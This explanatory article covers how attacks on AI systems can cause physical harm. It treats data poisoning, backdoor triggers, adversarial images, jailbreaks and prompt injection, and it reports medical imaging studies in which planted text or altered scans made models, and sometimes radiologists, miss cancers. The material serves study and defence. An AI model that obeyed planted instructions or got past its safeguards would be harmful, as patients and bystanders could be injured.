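# How AI security concerns extend from digital systems to physical harms

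## How a weakness in an AI system can lead to physical harm

AI security is the study of how people attack, mislead or misuse artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how the builders of those systems can defend them. The field grew out of computer security and long dealt with digital losses, such as stolen models, leaked records and spam that got past a filter. As hospitals, carmakers and factories adopted AI, and chatbots began to answer questions on almost any subject, researchers also began to study when such failures injure people. Physical harm means injury, death, or damage to property or infrastructure. Lost data, lost money and interrupted services are not included.

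### Safety and security

In engineering, safety means protection against accidents, and security means protection against intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies both terms to AI. It defines an AI system as safe if the system avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even under uncertainty about its inputs, goals or training data. A secure system is defined as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation.

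A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes the number again and compares. This catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve from changing the message on purpose, because she knows the rule too and can attach a new checksum to the altered text. To stop Eve, Alice has to compute the number from both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

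Engineers can often estimate the likelihood of accidents from the frequency of past failures, but an attacker deliberately looks for rare faults. As Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), a fault might occur by chance once in a million times, while an attacker who controls what triggers it can cause it every time.

An intruder who takes over a self-driving car's software could cause the car to hit a pedestrian. In the terms of Lin and colleagues, the break-in is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. Standards for machines have started to cover both. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists cybersecurity requirements among the main changes in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that was last updated in 2011.

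Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. Qi and colleagues put more weight on what is being protected. For them, safety means protecting the outside world from harm by the system, and security means protecting the system from harm by outsiders. Other researchers use "AI safety" to cover both, including malicious use. These differences can affect regulation. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which academics call for "AI safety" regulation to address attacks, but policymakers understand the term in its narrower sense and leave attacks out. In nuclear power, safety and security have had separate negotiations and treaties for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities share more of what they know.

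### The basic attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by when they happen.

In data poisoning, an attacker puts false or harmful material in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. With a backdoor, one form of data poisoning, the model works normally until a particular pattern or phrase appears in its input. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or someone would notice the misbehavior.

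An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often in a way people do not notice, so that a model misreads it. Making one requires no access to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases: image software that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes, and recognition systems that misidentified people wearing glasses.

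Prompt injection arose with language models. An application usually joins its developer's instructions and outside content, such as an email or a web page, into a single input, so an attacker can plant text or an image in that content that the model treats as an instruction. The user may well be the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

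Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account suspensions. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, states that no current generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. One reason it gives is that such systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use. Some theoretical results also set limits on how well popular defences can work. Developers adopt defences that seem effective in practice, but a new attack may defeat them.

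How much the attacker knows affects how to interpret any result in this field. In a white-box experiment, the researchers have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and internal design. This assumption is generous to the attacker and is mainly useful for finding the worst case. In a black-box experiment, the researchers can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs, which is closer to an ordinary outsider's position. A very high success rate in a white-box experiment may therefore be a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

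Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have shown provides almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### Three routes from model to injury

A model's output, such as a label, a paragraph, a score or a motor command, injures someone only when a person or a machine acts on it. So, as Qi and colleagues put it, a security failure can lead to harm but need not. The routes to injury differ in who or what acts on the output and in how much time anyone has to intervene.

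A weakness in an AI system can lead to physical harm when a person trusts the system's wrong output. For example, an attacker might alter a scan before a hospital's software reads it, or might have poisoned the software's training data long before, so that the software misses a tumour. If the radiologist accepts the report, the patient goes home untreated. The software could also report a tumour that isn't there, which could lead to surgery on a healthy person. The hospital can prevent some of these errors by controlling who has access to its stored images. The radiologist can catch them by examining the scan as well as the report, though this is less reliable if the alteration also fools people. A repeat scan or a biopsy may also expose the mistake later. Several trained people are involved, and they usually have days or weeks to notice a problem. The weak point is automation bias, the habit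 of accepting a computer's output without enough scrutiny, because a doctor who signs whatever the software reports won't catch its errors.

A weakness in an AI system can lead to physical harm in the same way without an attacker or a doctor being involved. Lin and colleagues describe a chatbot that gives incorrect medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a user who relies on that advice. The user is the only person who could catch the error before it hurts them, but they asked because they did not know the answer.

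Physical harm can also result when someone who already wants to do harm uses a model to learn how. GAO lists advice on building weapons, committing crimes and self-harm among the harmful content that such systems can produce. The model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, or the developer's staff may suspend the account. A jailbreak can get past these safeguards, and so can a question that looks ordinary, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. In the second case, the system may have no fault and may simply have answered a person who meant harm. That person still has to understand the answer, obtain what they need, make the plan work and carry it out. A seller can refuse a purchase, a relative or the police can notice, and many plans fail through incompetence. Most of the opportunities to stop the person arise outside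 the AI company, which is one reason a successful jailbreak is poor evidence that an injury will follow.

Qi and colleagues describe critics who dismissed jailbreaks because the weapons advice they produced was naive and impractical. The security side replies that a safeguard people can break has failed, whatever the model produced on that occasion, and that the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. Both views can be right, because the critics were describing the danger from the models of 2024, and the quality of the advice changes from one model to the next.

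On the remaining route, a machine acts on the model's output with no person in between. Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine which senses and moves, such as a robot, drone or vehicle. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide it into layers. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings, a decision layer chooses what to do, and a control layer turns the choice into movement. The movement changes the surroundings, which the machine then senses again, and small errors grow as this loop repeats. Imagine a robot arm that passes parts to a worker. Its camera software places the worker's hand five centimetres from where it really is. The planning software treats that position as exact and picks a path that should clear the hand by three centimetres. The control software follows the path precisely, and the arm hits the hand at full speed, even though every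 component after the camera worked correctly. Ma and colleagues find that one layer seldom passes its uncertainty on to the next, so the robot goes ahead when it should slow down and look again.

An attacker can enter this loop at any layer. *AI is interacting with the real world*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article, describes a car whose controls someone has inverted, so that it slows when it should accelerate. Most of its examples are hypothetical, but it proposes specific protections, including limits built into the hardware and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. A second sensor that contradicts the first, or a bystander who reaches the stop button, may also prevent harm, though a bystander can't be relied on at motorway speed.

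Here too, harm can occur without an attacker. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, and acting as intended 99% of the time, makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these mistakes would presumably hurt nobody. Most of the roughly 5 million industrial robots now in use repeat a single task, and the more versatile robots that run on AI are still unreliable. Weaknesses in AI systems can therefore directly cause physical harm in fewer places than the number of robots suggests, though self-driving taxis already carry passengers in big cities.

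The routes to physical harm can combine. In another of the World Economic Forum's imagined cases, an intruder reprograms the picking system of a pharmaceutical warehouse, which then puts the wrong medicines into correctly labelled containers. The machine's error leads to harm when patients trust the label and take the medicine. A pharmacist might catch the error, but most people would check the label, which wouldn't reveal it.

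### From altered images to clinics, roads, robots and chatbots

The first poisoning attacks targeted digital systems. Vassilev and colleagues date them to 2006, against software that detected computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. In the 2010s, researchers turned to images after finding that slight changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. They then experimented with road signs and, later, altered cancer scans. Robots were also changing. Ma and colleagues describe a progression from the factory arms of the 1980s, which followed fixed rules, through robots that learned to see, to the robots of the 2020s, which take plans from language models. When chatbots spread after late 2022, jailbreaks became a separate field of research, and researchers began to test whether chatbots would help people plan attacks. By July 2024, Vassilev and colleagues had counted more than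 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning since 2021. Security research has since extended to robots controlled by language models. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) reports that a team at Binghamton University used hidden trigger words in a language model to make a robot act dangerously, and *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test of whether models in control of real robot arms would refuse hazardous tasks.

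### Kinds of evidence

These studies address different questions, and treating one kind as another causes much confusion. A laboratory attack that works on every image shows that the attack is possible, but not whether anyone has tried it in a hospital. Incident databases record real events, but they usually lack a count of the times the same system worked, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

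| Kind of evidence | What people do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Experts reason through a chain of events from fault to injury | How could harm come about, and where could someone stop it? |
| Laboratory experiment | Researchers attack a system under conditions they control; in a reader study, clinicians interpret images and researchers count their errors | Can the attack work, and how often does it work under those conditions? |
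| Covert test | Testers use a public product as an ordinary customer would, without telling the company | Do the safeguards work in the product that people actually use? |
| Controlled trial | Researchers assign people at random to do a task with or without AI | How much uplift does the AI give? |
| Case record | Police, courts or journalists reconstruct a single event | Did someone use AI in this event, and for what? |
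| Incident data | Regulators, companies or volunteers collect many reports | Which kinds of failure recur, and in which settings? |

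## Why physical consequences change the assessment of risk

Engineers and regulators usually judge a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the two. The simplest way to combine them is multiplication. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance each year of destroying a €50,000 machine has an expected cost of €500 a year, and so does a fault with a 1 in 10 chance each year of doing €5,000 of damage. A company that can afford either loss can treat the two faults as equal.

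Risk can still be calculated as likelihood times severity when the harm is an injury, but both are harder to estimate. Severity depends on the system's surroundings. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2026 guidance on medical device cybersecurity gives the example of a thermometer, which poses little cybersecurity risk on its own but much more if it feeds readings into a safety-critical control loop. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about single movements. A robot that pushes an object to the edge of a table may be tidying up, or it may be about to drop the object on a person. A developer therefore can't judge how severe a model's errors are without knowing where people will use it.

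Past failures help estimate how likely accidents are, but the FDA holds that neither historical data nor modelling can give a likelihood for cybersecurity incidents. It instead asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness. For devices already on the market, FDA guidance combines exploitability with the severity of harm to patients. This is a reasonable way to decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it does not estimate how many patients will be hurt, because attackers may ignore an easy target or pursue a hard one.

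### Recovery, repair and shutdown

Physical harm is often harder to reverse than digital harm, and a defender who can't repair the damage afterwards can tolerate fewer failures. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup and a bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can undo a death. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of embodied AI, treats the ability to recover from a failure as a separate requirement from the ability to withstand one, because physical actions are typically irreversible and a robot needs different mechanisms once something has gone wrong. The difference is one of degree, since most broken bones heal and a hospital can't recall medical records that a thief has published.

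There may also be very little time to intervene. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second, so if a passenger needs two seconds to understand a fault and take the wheel, the car travels about 60 metres in that time. A security team that discovers an intruder on a company's website within an hour has done well, but a response that slow would not help the passenger. Other physical processes are slower. A reservoir may take hours to rise to a dangerous level, which gives its operators time to act if they know it is rising.

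Short deadlines also limit which protections are usable. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers operational technology, the computers that run physical processes in places such as power stations, water works and factories. A password-protected screen lock is a minor nuisance on an office computer, but on a chemical plant's console it could delay an operator during an emergency. NIST's rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

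Flaws in physical systems also take longer to fix. The owner of a website can often fix a flaw the same day. In operational technology, according to NIST, both the vendor and the user have to test an update thoroughly, and the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. The equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical office technology, and some of it runs operating systems that no vendor still supports. Attackers' methods improve during that time. If a tester can exploit a weakness in a medical device before it goes on sale, the FDA expects the weakness to become easier to exploit over the device's life, while the manufacturer finds it harder to fix.

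Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research laboratory for the safety of AI in machines, apply this to fleets of robots. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot by changing what runs on its own servers, but withdrawing a faulty robot may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make withdrawal quicker, but it would also give attackers a way in.

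Switching the system off is the usual last resort. This works well for a web server, where the main cost is lost business, but stopping a physical system can endanger people. A patient who can't breathe unaided may die if a ventilator stops and nobody takes over by hand. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a collision, and to reach the hard shoulder it needs working steering and a correct view of the traffic, which may be what has failed. Even in a city, a stationary car can be a hazard if it blocks an ambulance. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which driverless taxis ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and obstructed traffic for hours.

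Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each machine, and sometimes for each moment. An industrial press may be safe once it stops, but a kitchen robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil over a child is still dangerous. Alt and colleagues consider safe behaviour in a kitchen with a child an open problem because nobody can list all the situations in advance.

### How an average hides a targeted attack

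Developers often report a model's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, but this can be a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do. Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show cancer. It misses 5 percent of the cancers, or 5, and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the 9,900 healthy scans, or 495. It makes 500 errors in all, so its accuracy is 95 percent.

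An attacker now alters 10 chosen cancer scans, and the software misses 9 of them. It still misses 5 percent of the other 90, or 4.5 on average, so expected misses rise from 5 to 13.5. The 8.5 extra errors lower accuracy across all 10,000 scans by 0.085 percentage points.

| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of missed cancers | 5 | 13.5 |
| Share of cancers the software finds | 95% | 86.5% |
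| Chance of a miss for each of the 10 chosen patients | 5% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94.915% |

Nobody watching the overall accuracy would notice 8.5 extra errors, because if errors occur independently, chance typically moves the yearly number of false alarms by about 22 in either direction. The number of missed cancers is a better warning sign because it normally varies by only about 2, so a count of 13 or 14 would stand out. But the hospital may learn of a missed cancer only when the patient comes back with symptoms, possibly years later.

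An attacker who wanted to hurt one particular patient would need to alter only one scan. If the attack had a 90 percent chance of success, expected misses would rise from 5 to 5.85, and the increase would not show up in any yearly statistic.

Accuracy is an average over the cases that happen to arrive, but an attacker chooses the cases. A hospital that wants to know about both ordinary errors and attacks has to measure accuracy on ordinary scans and the attack success rate separately, because neither can be calculated from the other. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the result the attacker wanted, which is 90 percent in this example.

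### Safety engineering against an adversary

Industries that run dangerous machines already have methods for preventing injuries, which usually begin with hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes each quantity in the process and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more, less or the reverse. For each deviation, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and safeguards. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) applies HAZOP to the gates that release excess water from a dam and identifies 18 deviations.

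Engineers add limits that don't depend on the main controller. A drug pump may have a maximum rate that its dosing software can't exceed, and a robot may have a separate device that cuts the power above a certain speed. Many chemical plants and refineries have a second system, with its own sensors and valves, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls, but that some modern versions communicate with those controls.

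Safety assessments often treat faults as random. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) describes how carmakers model hardware failures under the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. Defective parts fail early, and the failure rate then settles at a low, constant level until the parts wear out. Because the rate is steady during that period, engineers can calculate how often a part will fail and add a backup if it would fail too often.

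The benefit of a backup depends on whether the two parts fail independently. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that each of two protections fails on its own when someone needs it, and let $q_{cc}$ be the chance that a single event, or common cause, defeats both. The chance that both fail is then

$$P = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

If two protections each fail once in 100 times and their failures have no common cause, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Adding a common cause with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the combined failure about 11 times as likely. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses this kind of calculation to show that an unlikely common cause can outweigh everything else. For accidents, the common cause might be a flood or a shared power supply.

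An attacker can also be a common cause of failures. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, objects that safety analysts may assume unexpected events are independent or random, while an attacker might be able to produce any pattern of unlikely events. Frempong-Kore and colleagues found this problem in the dam they analysed. Two water-level sensors protect against the failure of either one, but if both report over the same network, an intruder there may be able to falsify both readings and silence the alarm. The ordinary HAZOP had listed a wrong reading and a missing alarm as separate deviations, and neither was unusual. The danger came from someone causing both at once when the water was high. Mechanical faults also tend to be noticeable, as when a jammed gate makes a noise, whereas an intruder can try to make everything look normal.

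The same assumption appears in newer designs for AI. In a Simplex architecture, a simple, carefully checked component monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that such a system stays safe when only its learned obstacle detector fails. The proof assumes that the safety layer is reliable and that certain other components work correctly. These assumptions are sensible for accidents, but an attacker may be able to make them false.

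Attackers can also target fallback states. Feng and colleagues describe attacks in which false sensor signals make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there, so the safety response itself creates the danger. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated chemical plant and found that the prescribed response to a fault could temporarily expose computers that were normally out of reach. A critical failure looked impossible when their analysis ended with the safety response, but extending the analysis past that point showed that it was possible.

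Safety engineering still helps against attackers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protections that rely on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources, which also make an attacker's job harder. An attacker can't reprogram a steel stop over a network, for example. The FDA recommends assessing safety and security separately, then checking that the measures for one don't create new risks for the other.

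Limits on speed or dose don't prevent every harm. A drug pump whose maximum dose suits a large adult could still give a small child an overdose. Some outputs, such as an incorrect report that a scan is normal, have no speed or dose to limit, so protection has to come from another reading or another test.

### The case that physical barriers limit the harm

Physical attacks will probably remain rarer and smaller than digital ones. Someone can send a fraudulent email to a million people from home, but someone who wants to deceive cars' cameras with altered signs has to place a sign beside each road and risk being seen each time. A person who asks a chatbot about a weapon still has to obtain materials and, for some weapons, needs laboratory skill. If software fails, walls, fuses, valves and distance can still limit the harm.

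Frempong-Kore and colleagues recount two intrusions that support the last point, though both involved ordinary control systems rather than AI. In April 2025, pro-Russian hackers opened the floodgates of a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 7.2 million litres of water over four hours before the operators noticed. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was far below its flood capacity. In 2013, Iranian hackers got into the control system of a dam in Rye Brook, New York, but couldn't move its gate because staff had disconnected it for maintenance.

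But these cases offer limited reassurance. The outcome owed a good deal to luck, since nobody had designed the low river or the maintenance work as a defence. The Norwegian attack also required little technical skill, which counts against the idea that lack of skill will keep most attackers out.

The argument about scale is strongest where the attacker has to be at the scene and weaker where many machines share the same software. Feng and colleagues point out that fleets of robots may draw on shared models and updates, so one act of data poisoning or one corrupted update could affect all of them. The harm would still vary from place to place, since a robot that moves suddenly in an empty warehouse would injure nobody.

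Experiments can settle some questions about the physical risk of an attack. Engineers can give testers full control of a machine's software and measure the highest speed, force or dose the testers achieve with the physical limits in place. They can also check whether a break-in that defeats one protection defeats its backup, or stage a fault in a simulator and time the operators' response. Researchers can try the same attack on many units of a product to see how well it scales, or compare what people with different levels of training can do.

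Estimates of how often people will attempt an attack are much harder to test. Known incidents give only a minimum, because some attacks go unnoticed or unreported, and a decade with few attacks is weak evidence of what people will attempt with new tools. The two dam cases also can't show how often physical barriers hold, because intrusions that do no damage may never become news.

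## Experiments on AI that reads medical images

On 11 April 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of the first AI system that can diagnose a disease from an image without a clinician's input. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Four days later, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that they could make similar software give the wrong answer on every image they tested when they had full access to it.

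### Images that fool only the software

The team built three classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, and modelled them on well-known published systems. One looked for diabetic retinopathy, one for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. The team then made changes to the test images that were too small for a person to notice. In the white-box test they attacked the classifier directly, and in the black-box test they used a substitute they had trained separately.

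| Share of images the software classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Altered images, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered images, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 0 percent is worse than chance, because the alterations pushed the software towards the wrong answer. In the white-box test, its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 100 percent, compared with 90 to 96 percent on unaltered images. A hospital that asked doctors to check only the cases where the software was uncertain would have missed these errors.

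The black-box test still favored the attacker, because the substitute model had the same design as the target. An outsider who guessed the design wrong might do worse. Finlayson and colleagues expected the design to be fairly easy to guess, since most successful medical classifiers at the time started from one of a few public designs.

A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that the most likely motive for such attacks was money. Medical fraud in the United States was already a $250 billion industry, and insurers were starting to use machine learning to check claims. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when its software classified the mole as melanoma, a dishonest dermatologist could alter photographs of harmless moles and charge for every operation. Finlayson told Axios, for *A blind spot for medical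 AI* (2019), that there are "way more effective ways to kill a person", and he didn't expect murderers to use the method.

Billing fraud can cause physical harm when patients have surgery they don't need. The 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Insurers could have the opposite incentive. If a rule required them to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed retinopathy, they could save money by altering images of mild cases, and some patients would go without treatment. Either kind of fraud would be hard to prove in borderline cases, where specialists often disagree about the diagnosis.

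This was an argument about incentives. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no attack of this kind in health care, although they considered cruder manipulation of billing codes extremely common.

### Scans that fool radiologists too

One of Finlayson's altered X-rays would look ordinary to a radiologist, who could still read it correctly. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) changed the visible content of computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture, so a radiologist could be misled too. The researchers used a generative model to add lung tumours to healthy patients' scans or remove them from cancer patients' scans.

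Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, of which 70 were fakes. For the first 80 scans, they didn't know what the experiment was about. The team then told them about the tampering and asked them to pick out the fakes among the remaining 20.

| Share of tampered scans that radiologists misdiagnosed | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
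| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. The results section gives slightly different ones, 99.2 and 95.8 percent before the warning and 70 and 90 percent after it. A count by patient from the paper's table gives 89 of 90 readings for added tumours and 81 of 90 for removed ones. By any of these counts, the fakes nearly always deceived the radiologists when they had no reason to suspect tampering. On the authentic scans in that round, they found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so the tampering must account for almost all of the errors.

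How much the warning helped is much less certain. Only 10 of the last 20 scans were fakes, five of each kind, so the three radiologists made 15 readings of each kind. The 60 percent error rate is consistent with 9 errors in 15. Even if the readings were independent, a true error rate anywhere between about 32 and 84 percent would fit that result. The warned radiologists also had an advantage they would not have in a hospital, because half of their scans were fakes. A radiologist who knows that tampering is possible but may never see a case in their career would probably be less alert.

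Mirsky and colleagues argue that three radiologists were enough because they agreed closely, so adding more would be unlikely to change the result. This is reasonable for the unwarned round because the error rates were so high. The argument is weaker for the warned round, in which only one of the three noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes.

The team ran the same scans through lung cancer screening software that had won a 2017 competition with a $1 million prize. The paper describes the software as completely fooled, but its table shows that the software reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours the team had removed from the scans.

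The radiologists judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. Lung biopsies can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung, so a healthy patient could be hurt well before anyone discovered the mistake. Delayed treatment could harm a patient whose real tumour had been removed from the scan.

The quality of the fakes mattered a lot. When the team instead automatically pasted copies of real tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Generative models have improved greatly since this 2019 comparison.

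### Models that also read text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it is open to prompt injection through words inside an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), with 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Reka Core. They used images from 18 cancer patients, including CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, views from inside the gut, and microscope slides. The planted text was an instruction to describe the organ as healthy.

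| | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate here is roughly the miss rate under attack minus the miss rate without one, so it leaves out cancers that the model would have missed anyway. Under attack, Reka Core missed a slightly larger share of cancers than GPT-4o. Its attack success rate was lower only because it also missed more cancers without an attack.

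The models also read images poorly without any attack. They named the organ correctly only 59 to 80 percent of the time, and even the best missed about one cancer in six, although the team had picked cancers that were easy to see. A hospital would have had good reason to reject all four for these errors alone. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. For CT and MRI, the models were given one slice, whereas a radiologist would look through the whole scan.

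Clusmann and colleagues also tested faint text that a person would be unlikely to notice. It worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 33 percent with faint text and 58 percent with obvious text. With some models, an attacker may therefore face a trade-off between hiding the text from staff and making sure that the model reads it.

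#### Pen marks on slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides with a pen, to mark a suspicious area or note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) asked whether such notes could mislead a model even without an attacker. Five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases. On average, 30.1 percent of the cases had at least one marked slide, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable writing.

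The researchers then added their own labels to slide images and asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the stage of a bowel cancer, the number of lymph nodes with cancer, and the type of mutation in a thyroid cancer. This produced 3,888 observations. The models copied the label and made little use of the tissue. All three scored 0 percent when the label was wrong. With a correct label, the two Claude models scored 100 percent and GPT-4o scored 84 percent. Without labels, average accuracy on the three tasks ranged from 31 to 64 percent.

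Without a logo on the slide, accuracy in identifying where the cancer came from was between 18 and 43 percent. It fell to between 0 and 9 percent when a prostate cancer slide carried the logo of an invented "National Ovarian Cancer Center", or when an ovarian cancer slide carried the logo of an invented prostate cancer center.

Clusmann and colleagues call this incidental prompt injection, although a pen mark doesn't give the model an instruction. The model treats the mark as evidence, and it usually is good evidence, because a pathologist wrote it after examining the tissue. A model that copied every label might therefore score very well in a hospital's own trial. But copying would be dangerous when a note referred to a different part of the slide or recorded a first impression that the pathologist later corrected. The model also couldn't catch the pathologist's errors, which is presumably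 what the hospital wanted a second opinion for. Because the researchers wrote the misleading labels themselves, the 0 percent and 30.1 percent figures can't be combined to estimate how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. That estimate would also require knowing how often real notes are wrong.

#### Surgical video

A surgeon may have only seconds to respond to bleeding, without the chance a pathologist has to look at a slide again. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 video clips from operations and endoscopies. The eight tasks included noticing bleeding, finding polyps, and spotting sponges or needles that a surgical team might leave inside a patient. The attacks placed false text on the video, either briefly or for the whole clip.

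| Accuracy across all tasks | No attack | Brief false text at the start | False text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30 percentage points under the longest attack, compared with 52 for its predecessor. The newer model also sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video, but it was still wrong half the time. All three developers (Google, OpenAI and Alibaba) had released newer models than those tested by the time the study came out in July 2026.

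A false caption that there was no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding from 100 to 77 percent. A false caption that there was bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without any from 70 to 3 percent. Each result is based on only ten clips. In the bleeding tests, the surgeon would be watching the same video and would be unlikely to overlook a serious bleed because of a caption. Errors in counting sponges seem more likely to cause injury. A sponge may be out of the surgeon's view, and a team that had come to rely on an automatic count might close the wound with it still inside.

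### Newer attacks on medical images

Two studies from the second half of 2026 returned to alterations that contain no text. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays so that they still looked natural. They measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that software gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For three classifiers that detect several diseases at once, the AUROC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49.

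Pal and colleagues also had a clinician compare the images. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9 percent of the altered images in a test with one disease, and for 73.8 percent in a test with several. In about a quarter of the images in the second test, then, the redrawing had changed what the clinician saw, so the software's changed answers may have been correct. The researchers call the clinician evaluation an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

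In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked the image tokenizer, a component that many models share. It converts a picture into a series of codes, which the rest of the model reads. The researchers used only a tokenizer that anyone can download, with no access to the language model and no knowledge of what the user would ask. After they attacked LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that Microsoft released for research, only 1 percent of its answers were still correct. It diagnosed advanced retinopathy in a healthy eye and labeled a malignant skin lesion benign.

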